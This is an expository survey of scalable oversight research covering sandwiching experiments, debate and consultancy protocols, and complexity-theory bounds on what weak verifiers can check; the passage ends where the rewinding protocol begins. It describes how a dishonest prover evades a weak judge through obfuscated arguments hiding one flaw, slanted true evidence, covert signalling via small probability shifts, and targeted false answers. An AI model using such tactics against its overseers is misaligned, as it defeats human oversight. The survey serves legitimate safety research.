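# Controllable testbeds for scalable oversight, and how the verifier's capability limits what oversight can achieve

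## What a controllable test of oversight is

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better than its supervisor at the task. Many language models are trained using scores that a person, or another model standing in for a person, gives to their answers. Training makes the kinds of answers that score highly more frequent. This works as long as the scorer can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the system outperforms the scorer, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the scorer to notice, and scores start to depend on how convincing an answer looks. The weaker, trusted party that accepts or rejects answers is called the verifier (in a debate, the judge), and the stronger, untrusted system is called the prover.

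*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A human expert would have to read the same pages to produce one training label. A milder case arose in October 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the company had checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, but outside specialists had not yet examined it. Legal opinions and research plans can't be checked mechanically in this way.

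Researchers can tell whether an oversight method picks out the right answers only if they know which answers are right. They therefore test these methods on tasks where they hold the correct answers, called the ground truth, and hide them from the verifier. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model, and used the answer key only to measure the results. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) shows how far off a verifier's own assessment can be. Language models graded 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, and its grades put the answers' accuracy at 62.1% when it was actually 20.4%.

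Tasks with an answer key need oversight least, and we can only assume that results on them carry over to open-ended work.

### The 2022 proposal, and the limits of ordinary question sets

Much of the experimental work starts from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which developed a 2021 suggestion by Cotra called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people and less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the outcome at the end. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that here the experts can find their mistakes.

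In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used dataset labels in place of experts. Participants answered exam questions (from MMLU) and questions about short stories (from QuALITY) while chatting with an unreliable assistant. Alone, they scored 57.2% on MMLU and 48.6% on QuALITY. The assistant alone, at its best, scored 65.6% and 66.9%. Together they reached 75.4% and 76.8%, compared with published estimates of 90.0% and 93.5% for experts. The assistant helped, but participants could not reliably tell which answers were still wrong. When their pooled vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was correct 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. They also saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who commission software they cannot check.

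Ordinary question sets are poorly suited to finding where oversight fails, because their difficulty is not on a scale. Experimenters are limited to the questions that were collected and can't make the same question ten times larger. They also have little control over the verifier's ability. On each of two tasks, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants, because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, far above the others and above the model.

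Models may also have seen the answers. Bowman and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions like theirs are common on the web, so their assistant had to some extent trained for the task. Judges may have prior knowledge too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that experimenters must record what a judge believes before a debate, since accuracy afterwards may only reflect what the judge already knew. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) surveyed the available benchmarks in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and found most of them either saturated, with models already near full marks, or noisily labelled.

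A controllable testbed avoids much of this by generating its own problems, such as random logic puzzles of a chosen size. The program that generates a problem can also compute its answer, and a new problem is unlikely to be in any model's training data.

### Finding an answer and checking one

How much a weak verifier can do depends first on whether the task's solution can be checked quickly. A Sudoku puzzle may take an hour of trial and error to solve, but to check a finished grid, a person only has to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Someone who could never have solved the puzzle can do this without error, and so can supervise a far better solver.

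"White wins this chess position" is a different sort of claim, because it means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on until checkmate. A single game that White wins doesn't prove this, because Black might have played better. Suppose the win takes ten White moves and Black has thirty legal replies each time. Even if White's best answer to every reply is written down, a full check covers 30⁹ lines of play, or about twenty trillion. Some positions are quick to check, such as a mate in one move, but no known short check works for all positions. Complexity theory classifies problems partly by whether a correct answer can always be checked quickly.

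Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) make a related point about the board game Go in *AI safety via debate*. If AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, recommends a move, only a player roughly as strong can judge it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, and the two copies can play to the end, where a novice can count the score. The novice then judges the move from one line of play instead of the whole tree of possible games. That line is good evidence only if both sides play well, because even a bad move can win against a weak opponent.

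### Debate, consultancy and amplification

Debate extends this idea to questions in general. Two strong systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A weaker judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and in training the verdict serves as the reward. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one chain of objections until a debater has nothing left to add, rather than survey every destination. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer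 may differ between settings. Later experiments often assign the two sides opposing answers instead of letting them choose.

In consultancy, which is debate without the opponent, one strong system argues for an answer, the judge questions it for a fixed number of rounds, and the judge then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the procedure to Michael and colleagues in 2023 and notes that it resembles everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, distinguish two versions. In assigned consultancy the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. In open consultancy the consultant chooses. The version matters when researchers use consultancy as the baseline for debate, because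 a judge in an assigned debate always hears the case for the right answer, while a judge in assigned consultancy hears it only half the time. Some of debate's advantage therefore comes from the set-up.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of amplification in which an expert takes a hard question and writes an easier subquestion that would help answer it. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert combines the replies into an answer to the original question, and the model trains to produce that final answer directly. For example, to find how many invoices in a thousand-page ledger lack a signature, the expert asks one copy of the model about the first half and another about the second half, then adds the two numbers without reading the ledger. At first the copies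 can handle only a page or so, but a model that has learned to handle one page can help answer a question about two, and so on. The method works only if hard questions can be broken into easier ones. In the 2018 experiments a hand-written program did this, so they don't show whether people can do it for real problems.

### The four settings of a testbed

A testbed that can locate a limit on oversight lets the experimenter separately set the problem's size or complexity, the verifier's capacity, the prover's strength and the optimisation pressure.

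Problem size is the simplest property to set. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, the goal is to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, and the experimenter can change both numbers. Guan and colleagues ran their protocol on computations that make between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ queries to an oracle, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. The largest computation is about 260,000 times the size of the smallest.

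Verifier capacity covers several different shortages, and an experiment should say which of them it imposes.

- Computing time: Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes for questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.
- Query budget, the number of facts the verifier may look up: the judge in Irving and colleagues' image experiment had to recognise a handwritten digit from four or six pixels.
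- Skill: in one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and the debater 62.5%.
- Training for the protocol: a judge that has practised on debate transcripts may do better than an otherwise identical judge that has only ever answered questions directly.

These shortages call for different remedies. A judge who cannot see an article needs someone to quote the right passage, but a judge who sees the whole problem and cannot follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore tested both situations. They expect the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems to include reasoning and creativity as well as information, whereas earlier debate experiments between language models had mostly hidden a text from the judge.

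Experimenters can vary the prover's strength while keeping the verifier fixed, usually by swapping in a larger model. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) instead gave some provers a calculator that the judge did not have. The capability gap, which is the difference between prover and verifier on some stated measure, is what matters for oversight. Elasky and colleagues measure it by how often each model solves the task alone, and their five pairings have gaps ranging from 8.5 to 50 percentage points.

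Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training favours prover answers that the judge scores highly. With no pressure, the judge sees whatever the prover first produces. In best-of-N selection, the prover draws N answers and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest, so a larger N means more pressure. Reinforcement learning over many steps applies still more. A judge that evaluates ordinary answers well can do badly on answers from a prover trained to raise its scores. More pressure can also widen the capability gap between prover and judge. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment, the prover began slightly below its judge on the task and overtook it after a little training.

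### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct, and answer accuracy is how often the prover's final answer is correct. They are easy to confuse, but one can be very high while the other is very low, as two invented cases of 100 questions show.

| | Correct answers from the prover | Correct answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Judge accuracy | Answer accuracy |
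|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 95% | 20% |
| Case B | 90 | 30 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 30% | 90% |

In case A, the prover's answers are nearly always wrong, and the judge's verdicts on them are nearly always correct. In case B, the prover is good, but the judge accepts every wrong answer and rejects two thirds of the right ones, so a developer who trained the prover on these verdicts would be rewarding it for getting worse.

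A judge's high accuracy may not show that oversight is working. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the prover chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose its side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything would therefore have scored above 90% without any oversight.

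Elasky and colleagues guard against this by reporting macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a label combines the share of answers given that label that deserve it with the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. If 90 answers in 100 are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of about 0.47, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

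Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure how much the prover gains from honesty. They have it argue once for the true answer and once for the false one, and each time they take the logarithm of the judge's belief in the answer being argued for. The measure is the first logarithm minus the second. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.29. The OpenTrust judge fully believes whichever answer is argued for, so the result is zero. The measure needs a prover that lies on instruction about as skilfully as a dishonest system would lie unprompted, and Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume this of current models.

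## Theory: what a weak judge can decide when two systems argue

A theorem about debate covers every question of a given kind and every strategy a debater could try, which no experiment can do, but it needs an exact definition of the judge. Irving and colleagues let the judge be any computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. They put no limit on the debaters' computing time. With these definitions, one can work out which questions the judge gets right as the debate gets longer.

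### From a judge alone to a long debate

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by what it takes to answer them. Each time the debate gets longer, the judge can decide the questions in a class that includes the previous one.

| Who speaks | Questions the judge can settle | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Those it can answer alone in polynomial time | P | Does this road network connect two given towns? |
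| One system, once | Those where every "yes" has a short certificate that the judge can check | NP | Does this Sudoku, on a grid of any size, have a solution? |
| One system, then an opponent | Those of the form "is there an x that no y defeats?" | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Can this budget pay for a power grid that supplies every town even if any tenth of its lines fail? |
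| Two systems, for polynomially many turns | Those a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in this game of Go with a limit on turns? |

In the power grid example, the first debater presents a plan and the opponent names a set of lines whose failure, it claims, would cut off a town. There are astronomically many possible sets, but the judge checks only the one the opponent named. A set that cuts off a town exists only if the plan is unsound, and in that case an opponent with unlimited computing time will find one. Each further turn adds another layer of move and reply, as in the chess example, and a debate with a fixed number of turns n reaches the nth level of the hierarchy.

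The step to PSPACE rests on the textbook fact that any PSPACE question can be written as a chain of this kind, of polynomial length, ending in a condition that a polynomial-time program can check. In Irving and colleagues' proof, the two debaters make the moves in the chain and the judge checks the final condition. If the answer is yes, the first debater always has a winning move, and if it is no, the second does. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though almost all specialists believe it.

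Irving and colleagues match the rows of the table to ways of training AI. Learning from labelled examples corresponds to the first row, reinforcement learning to the second, and games between two systems to the later ones. They call this an analogy and do not expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE. The analogy is meant to show that the judge's computing time need not be what limits the debaters.

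### One debate in full

Suppose a judge wants to know whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. Alone, the judge has to read every bit, because any unread bit could change the answer. The judge needs to read far fewer bits in a debate modeled on one that Irving and colleagues describe for counting prime numbers.

One debater, the claimant, says whether the number of 1s is odd or even in the whole string, in its left half and in its right half. The judge checks that the three statements are consistent, since the whole must be odd if exactly one half is odd and even otherwise. The other debater, the challenger, picks the half it disputes, and the claimant splits that half in the same way. Each split halves the disputed stretch, so a 1,024-bit string is down to one bit after ten splits. The judge reads that bit, and the claimant wins if it matches what the claimant said.

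Suppose the string has 517 ones, 260 on the left and 257 on the right, and the claimant falsely says "even". The true descriptions of the halves are "even" and "odd". The claimant has to misstate exactly one of them, because giving both correctly or misstating both would imply an odd total. The challenger picks the misstated half. The claimant is now defending a false statement about 512 bits and must again misstate one half at the next split. After ten splits it is misstating a single bit, and the judge can see that.

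Now suppose the claimant truthfully says "odd" and the challenger is the liar. The claimant describes both halves correctly, so whichever half the challenger picks, the statement about it is true. The same holds at every later split, so the bit the judge finally reads matches the claim. The liar therefore loses in either role, and the judge has made ten comparisons and read one bit of the string.

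This outcome depends on the honest side playing optimally. If the challenger picks the correctly described half even once, it has to dispute true statements from then on. A challenger that picks the falsely described half 95% of the time at each split gets through all ten splits and exposes the lie in only 60% of debates.

It also depends on the judge making no mistakes in the steps it checks. High average accuracy gives little protection, because a lying claimant chooses which half to misstate at each split and can therefore lead the debate to any bit it likes. If a judge reads 1,023 of the bits correctly but always misreads the remaining one, a claimant that knows which bit this is can steer the debate there and win every time, even though the judge is 99.9% accurate on single bits.

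### How many bits the judge has to read

The judge in the halving debate also reads the debaters' messages, which total 32 bits: the opening claim, two statements and one choice in each of ten rounds, and the final bit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how far one can reduce this number. They define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the input and the debaters' messages, for the debater on the correct side to be able to force a win. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the debate can be any length.

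The upper bound uses circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn two bits into one. If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The claimant writes down the output of every gate. The challenger names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or accepts the whole computation. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then the claimant's three values for its output and two inputs.

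For the string of 1,024 bits, 1,023 gates are enough if each computes whether its two inputs differ. The base-2 logarithm of 1,023 is about 10, so the judge needs about 13 bits. If the circuit uses only AND and OR gates, as in the paper, it needs about three times as many gates and the bound rises to about 15 bits. Ten of the 13 bits identify which gate to check, like telling a person to look at step 417. The judge reads less, but the claimant must write out more than a thousand intermediate results, compared with 21 statements in the halving debate.

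No protocol can do much better. Each lookup has two possible results, so a judge that makes ℓ lookups can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 different places across all possible results. If the answer depends on all 1,024 bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, and ten lookups reach only 1,023. A function that depends on all n of its input bits therefore needs more than log(n) lookups, and the judge must read between 11 and 13 bits to decide the odd-or-even question. Allowing the judge to choose its lookups at random and to be wrong in a third of cases lowers the minimum only to log(n) − 3, or 7 bits here.

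The paper's main theorem is that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the functions whose debate query complexity is O(log n), meaning at most some constant times log(n). PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by also giving the computer a text of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

For one direction, suppose a polynomial-time judge can decide a debate. A polynomial-size circuit can then carry out the judge's reasoning, and the claimant can write out that computation too, so the judge checks only one of its gates. In the other direction, a judge that makes a·log(n) lookups can look in only about nᵃ places across all possible runs, so a polynomial-size table can hold its whole procedure and serve as the extra text.

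Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 lookups, however complex the problem. But 20 is the logarithm of a million with the constant left out. If checking the debate takes a circuit of n³ gates, their bound gives 63 lookups. That is still tiny next to a million, and it may be possible to lower it. A proof that some problem in P needs log(n) + 6 lookups would also prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound for any explicit problem is about 5n. So nobody can currently rule out that every problem in P needs close to the minimum number of lookups.

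### Flaws that neither debater can find

These results all assume that the debaters can compute without limit, and they depend heavily on that assumption. In Irving and colleagues' debate about counting the primes among numbers of up to 200 bits, the judge only has to follow 200 splits, do some addition, and test one number. But the claimant has to know the count, which would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps by the fastest method the paper cites.

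A limited challenger may also know that a claim is false but be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported this in *Debate update* (2020), based on debates about physics problems in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They call it the obfuscated-arguments problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that nobody can locate, checking a random step finds the flaw once in a thousand tries. A system trained on such debates would win 999 times for each time it lost, and would learn to argue this way.

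They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. A debater defends a false statement F by choosing a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, it's the first, and if A is true, it's the second, because a true statement can't imply a false one. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way with fresh statements, which gives four assertions, one of them false. Ten rounds give 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false and each equally likely to be the false one. The argument splits in two at each step, as in the halving debate, but the challenger can no longer tell which half to dispute. If it guesses, it picks the right half at all ten splits in one of 1,024 debates on average.

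The judge can't just reject arguments of this kind, because honest ones may look the same. In both cases, one debater says a long argument is sound, the other says it must contain an error somewhere, and every step matters. Any step the judge checks will be right if the argument is honest, and almost always right if it isn't. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote two honest arguments about physics, each of which had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement, which they thought was probably too much to expect. They report that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, but they give only examples and no success rates.

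They conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time let the judge decide only problems in the complexity class MA, which is NP with a judge who may use random numbers and make occasional errors. Such a debate can settle little more than a single system could by giving the judge a certificate to check.

### Writing the whole argument out

One way around the problem is to ensure that the honest side can always find the error. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), both debaters follow the same agreed instructions, some of which call for human judgment. The claimant writes out every step, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest challenger can find the error by carrying out the instructions itself and looking for the first line that differs.

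The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limited work required of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs about T·log(T). The judge consults human judgment a constant number of times, however large T is. These limits hold even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing time.

One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions say to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its method. The claimant leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If the challenger objects, human raters look only at that study. The claimant wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

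Because people disagree, the protocol for this case treats human judgment as random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. The guarantee then requires that if the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by no more than some small amount, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most K times that amount. An average over many people meets this condition with a small K, but the odd-or-even question does not, because one changed answer flips the result.

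The number of human judgments grows with K² and not with T, but it is still large. With the constants printed in the paper, the judge draws 192 × (150K)² × ln(100) samples for the disputed step, or about 20 million when K is 1. Randomness in the judgments also doesn't account for errors that people share. If most raters miss the same flaw, their verdict counts as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some set of questions.

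The method also loses one attraction of debate, which was supposed to examine only the part of an argument in dispute. The claimant has to produce a complete argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part of the code works.

### Letting the challenger be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the short debate and changes the challenger's task. The protocol first appeared in 2025. The claimant, called the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The challenger, called the estimator, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn.

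In each round, the prover splits a claim, and the estimator's new figures imply a probability for that claim. The prover earns a reward if it correctly predicted how this probability differs from the estimator's earlier one. In the last round, human judgment replaces the new figures. The rewards grow each round, so an estimator that gives false figures early loses more when it is caught than it had gained.

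In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, the estimator's answer is that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The prover can pick any step, but that step is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by 0.001 and the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator has therefore refuted the argument without knowing where the flaw is.

The same answer also works against an honest prover. If all 1,000 steps are true and the estimator claims that one of them is wrong, the prover can again show only an error of 0.001. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. To win, an honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion is less sensitive to small errors in each step.

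The paper expresses this as a stability condition with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ·ε whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of differing from its true value. For the 1,000-step argument, ρ is 1,000, but for the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did, ρ is 4. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to change their result. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to flip, which gives a ρ of 1/0.25.

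Only honest provers need stability. Without it, the protocol may reject a true claim, so completeness can fail, but soundness still holds because a dishonest prover cannot expect to profit from a false claim. Under the theorem, the estimator needs not much more computing than the prover, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The 1,000-step example therefore illustrates the idea but could not run in a single round.

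Soundness also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the strategy the prover has already chosen. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

### The price of a sensitive argument

Those three researchers and one of the original authors later designed a simpler protocol for the same problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The claimant splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If the challenger proves by calculation that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise the challenger draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one until a human judge checks the last subclaim.

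The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many bits an algorithm must read. It is equivalent to the ρ of the earlier protocol, and it also determines how the challenger should draw statements to check. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and the claimant says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a false statement about one time in four. If the claimant says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false report is enough to make a false claim appear true, and the challenger may have to check all 50 to find it.

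When every split has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the debate goes d levels deep, each debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims per split, three levels and a ρ of 4, a complete check would cover 970,299 final statements. A single debate would catch the false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and the chance that 300 debates all miss it is less than 1%. The challenger needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but doesn't need to know which one is false. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives its guarantee for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

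Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find the flaw with reasonable probability. The odd-or-even debate is a bad case because an error in either half changes the result. This makes ρ equal to 2 at each of ten splits, so ρᵈ is 1,024, which is no saving over reading the string.

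This result is consistent with the 13 bits found earlier because the two figures measure different work. The judge reads 13 bits when the challenger already knows where the error is, while the 1,024 figure covers the work of the judge and the challenger together when neither knows. Whether a weak judge can rely on a few lookups therefore depends on what the challenger knows. For arguments with many levels or high sensitivity, finding the error can take as much work as checking everything.

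### Correct verdicts from slanted evidence

A guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict does not restrict which true statements the debaters use. Barnes and Christiano encountered one form of this problem in 2020, when debaters made statements that were each correct but together suggested the wrong answer. They added a question to every round, asking which answer the statements so far really support, so that the opponent could attack the implication itself.

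That remedy doesn't help when the slant concerns a matter outside the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But from the evidence that would have won, that debater picks items that also suggest neglected maintenance is the cause. Nobody asked about the cause, and no opponent has a reason to contest it.

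The analysis uses the doubly-efficient protocol with random human judgment, in which the claimant reports a probability at every step. The rules tolerate small deviations because honest estimates vary too. A claimant can use this tolerance to signal a hidden fact by shifting every report slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false. As long as the shift stays below 1/(2,400K), an honest challenger almost never objects, and the claimant wins about as often as before. However, the information available to the judge about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until the fact is fully disclosed. At the largest tolerated shift with K = 1, that product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps.

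The theorem measures how much information the transcript carries, but it does not show that a human judge would notice that information or be misled by it. The verdict on the original question stays correct. The bridge example suggests that a debater could steer people's beliefs in this way, but the theorem does not prove this.

Holland and colleagues propose a partial defence that lets the challenger also object to the average deviation over the last W steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift, so a longer window exposes smaller shifts. The window has to be longer than 256 steps to catch any of the shifts that pass the original check. The judge must then do more work to settle an objection, and a claimant can still slant its reports if the slant changes direction.

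## Theory: checking one untrusted system, and verifiers who make mistakes

The guarantees for debate all depend on the assumption that one debater is honest and capable enough to rebut a liar. If both debaters are dishonest, nobody objects to a false claim and the judge has no reason to reject it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, regard this assumption as debate's most worrying and ask whether a weak verifier can check a single prover without an opponent.

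### Why an honest opponent is hard to replace

For ordinary computations, the verifier doesn't need a second prover to argue against the first. Shamir proved in 1992 that one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. The verifier rewrites the computation as equations between polynomials and tests them at random points, where a false equation almost always fails. But to write the equations, it needs a description of every step of the computation, and nobody has such a description of human judgment, such as how a reviewer decides whether a contract clause is fair.

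Theorists therefore treat human judgment as an oracle. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle, as long as the prover and the verifier can both query it. Shamir's theorem fails for some oracles, but the debate result relativizes because the opponent can point to one wrong answer and the judge can check it with a single query. Irving and Marshall, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argued in 2025 that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. A theorem that relied on some special property of human judgment would be only as reliable as our knowledge of that property.

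Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover system can do this efficiently for every computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) illustrates the hard case with drug candidates. A table has a row for every candidate molecule and a column for every laboratory test, and the prover claims that some molecule passes every test. The mathematical version has m tests and 2ᵐ molecules, and each result is a coin flip.

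With 100 tests, about 37% of such tables contain no molecule that passes them all. These tables still contain, on average, about 100 molecules that fail exactly one test. A prover with unlimited computing time can find one of these and present it as perfect. A verifier who runs 50 of the 100 tests, chosen at random, misses the failure half the time. The other results carry no information about the failed test, so the verifier has to run nearly every test to catch it reliably. An honest opponent would name the test that the molecule fails.

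### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose 1,000 reviewers vote 700 to 300 in favour of a claim. The majority still favours the claim if any 199 votes change, so ε is 0.199. The odd-or-even question is not robust at all.

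The definition is stricter than it looks when later questions depend on earlier answers. If a changed answer leads to a different next question, the reply to that question counts as changed only if it is wrong for the new question. One early wrong answer can therefore alter all the later questions while counting as a single change, and a robust computation must still reach the same output.

To prove its claim, the prover lists every oracle question with its answer. Given these answers, the rest is an ordinary computation, so the prover can use a standard proof system to show that they lead to the claimed output. The verifier then picks t entries at random and asks the oracle those questions. If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be false, so the chance that the verifier finds no false answer is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. When ε is 0.2, 21 questions bring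 this below 1%, however long the list is.

The prover has to fix the list before it learns which entries the verifier will check, or it could answer those correctly and lie about the rest. The list is too long for the verifier to store, and Chen and colleagues solve this problem in two ways.

- Checksums: the prover sends short numbers computed from the list and proves that its later answers fit them. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing time. But the verifier's own work still grows with the size of the computation, and it has to ask the oracle more questions if the computation has many levels of questions that depend on earlier answers.
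- A cryptographic hash: the prover sends a short fingerprint of the list, which it can't match with a different list unless it breaks the cryptography. The number of oracle questions is then proportional to 1/ε, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input and check the sampled answers. The guarantee covers only provers limited to polynomial time.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, since people make mistakes and an output that depends on a single judgment means little. They suggest that researchers can make many tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

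This protects against random slips, but a dishonest prover puts its false answers where they change the outcome. Suppose nine reviewers judge each of the 1,000 passages in a contract, and the contract is acceptable only if a majority approves every passage. If one passage is bad, the prover has to misreport only five of the 9,000 answers. To have a five-in-six chance of catching at least one of them, the verifier would have to check about 2,700 answers, which is more work than asking one person about every passage. The claim that most passages are sound can be robust, but it can also be true of a contract with one ruinous clause.

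### Other assumptions about the oracle

The second assumption in *How to Avoid Debate* concerns the oracle rather than the computation. The oracle's answers must be the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most a fraction d/q of the points in a number system with q elements, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier then compares the prover's answer with the oracle's at one random point. If d is 1,000 and q is about 10¹², false answers pass this check with a probability of at most about one in a billion.

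The verifier makes a single oracle query, and the computation need not be robust. A database can serve as such an oracle because a standard construction extends its entries to a low-degree polynomial. But somebody has to supply the polynomial's values at points that don't correspond to any entry. A human reviewer can't judge such points, so the method does not yet apply to human judgment. Chen and colleagues present the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

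Chiesa and colleagues get around the impossibility another way, by having the oracle digitally sign every answer. The prover can't forge a signature, so the verifier can accept a signed answer without asking the question again. This works for every computation, robust or not, if the signer is trustworthy. But a human reviewer would have to make and sign every judgment in the computation. In the protocol for robust computations, the AI system can predict what people would say, and people need to answer only the sampled questions.

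### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues also assume a robust computation, but they fix the prover's answers without cryptography. Their method relies on the verifier's ability to run an AI system on its own machine, save the system's complete state and restore it later.

The protocol has four main steps.

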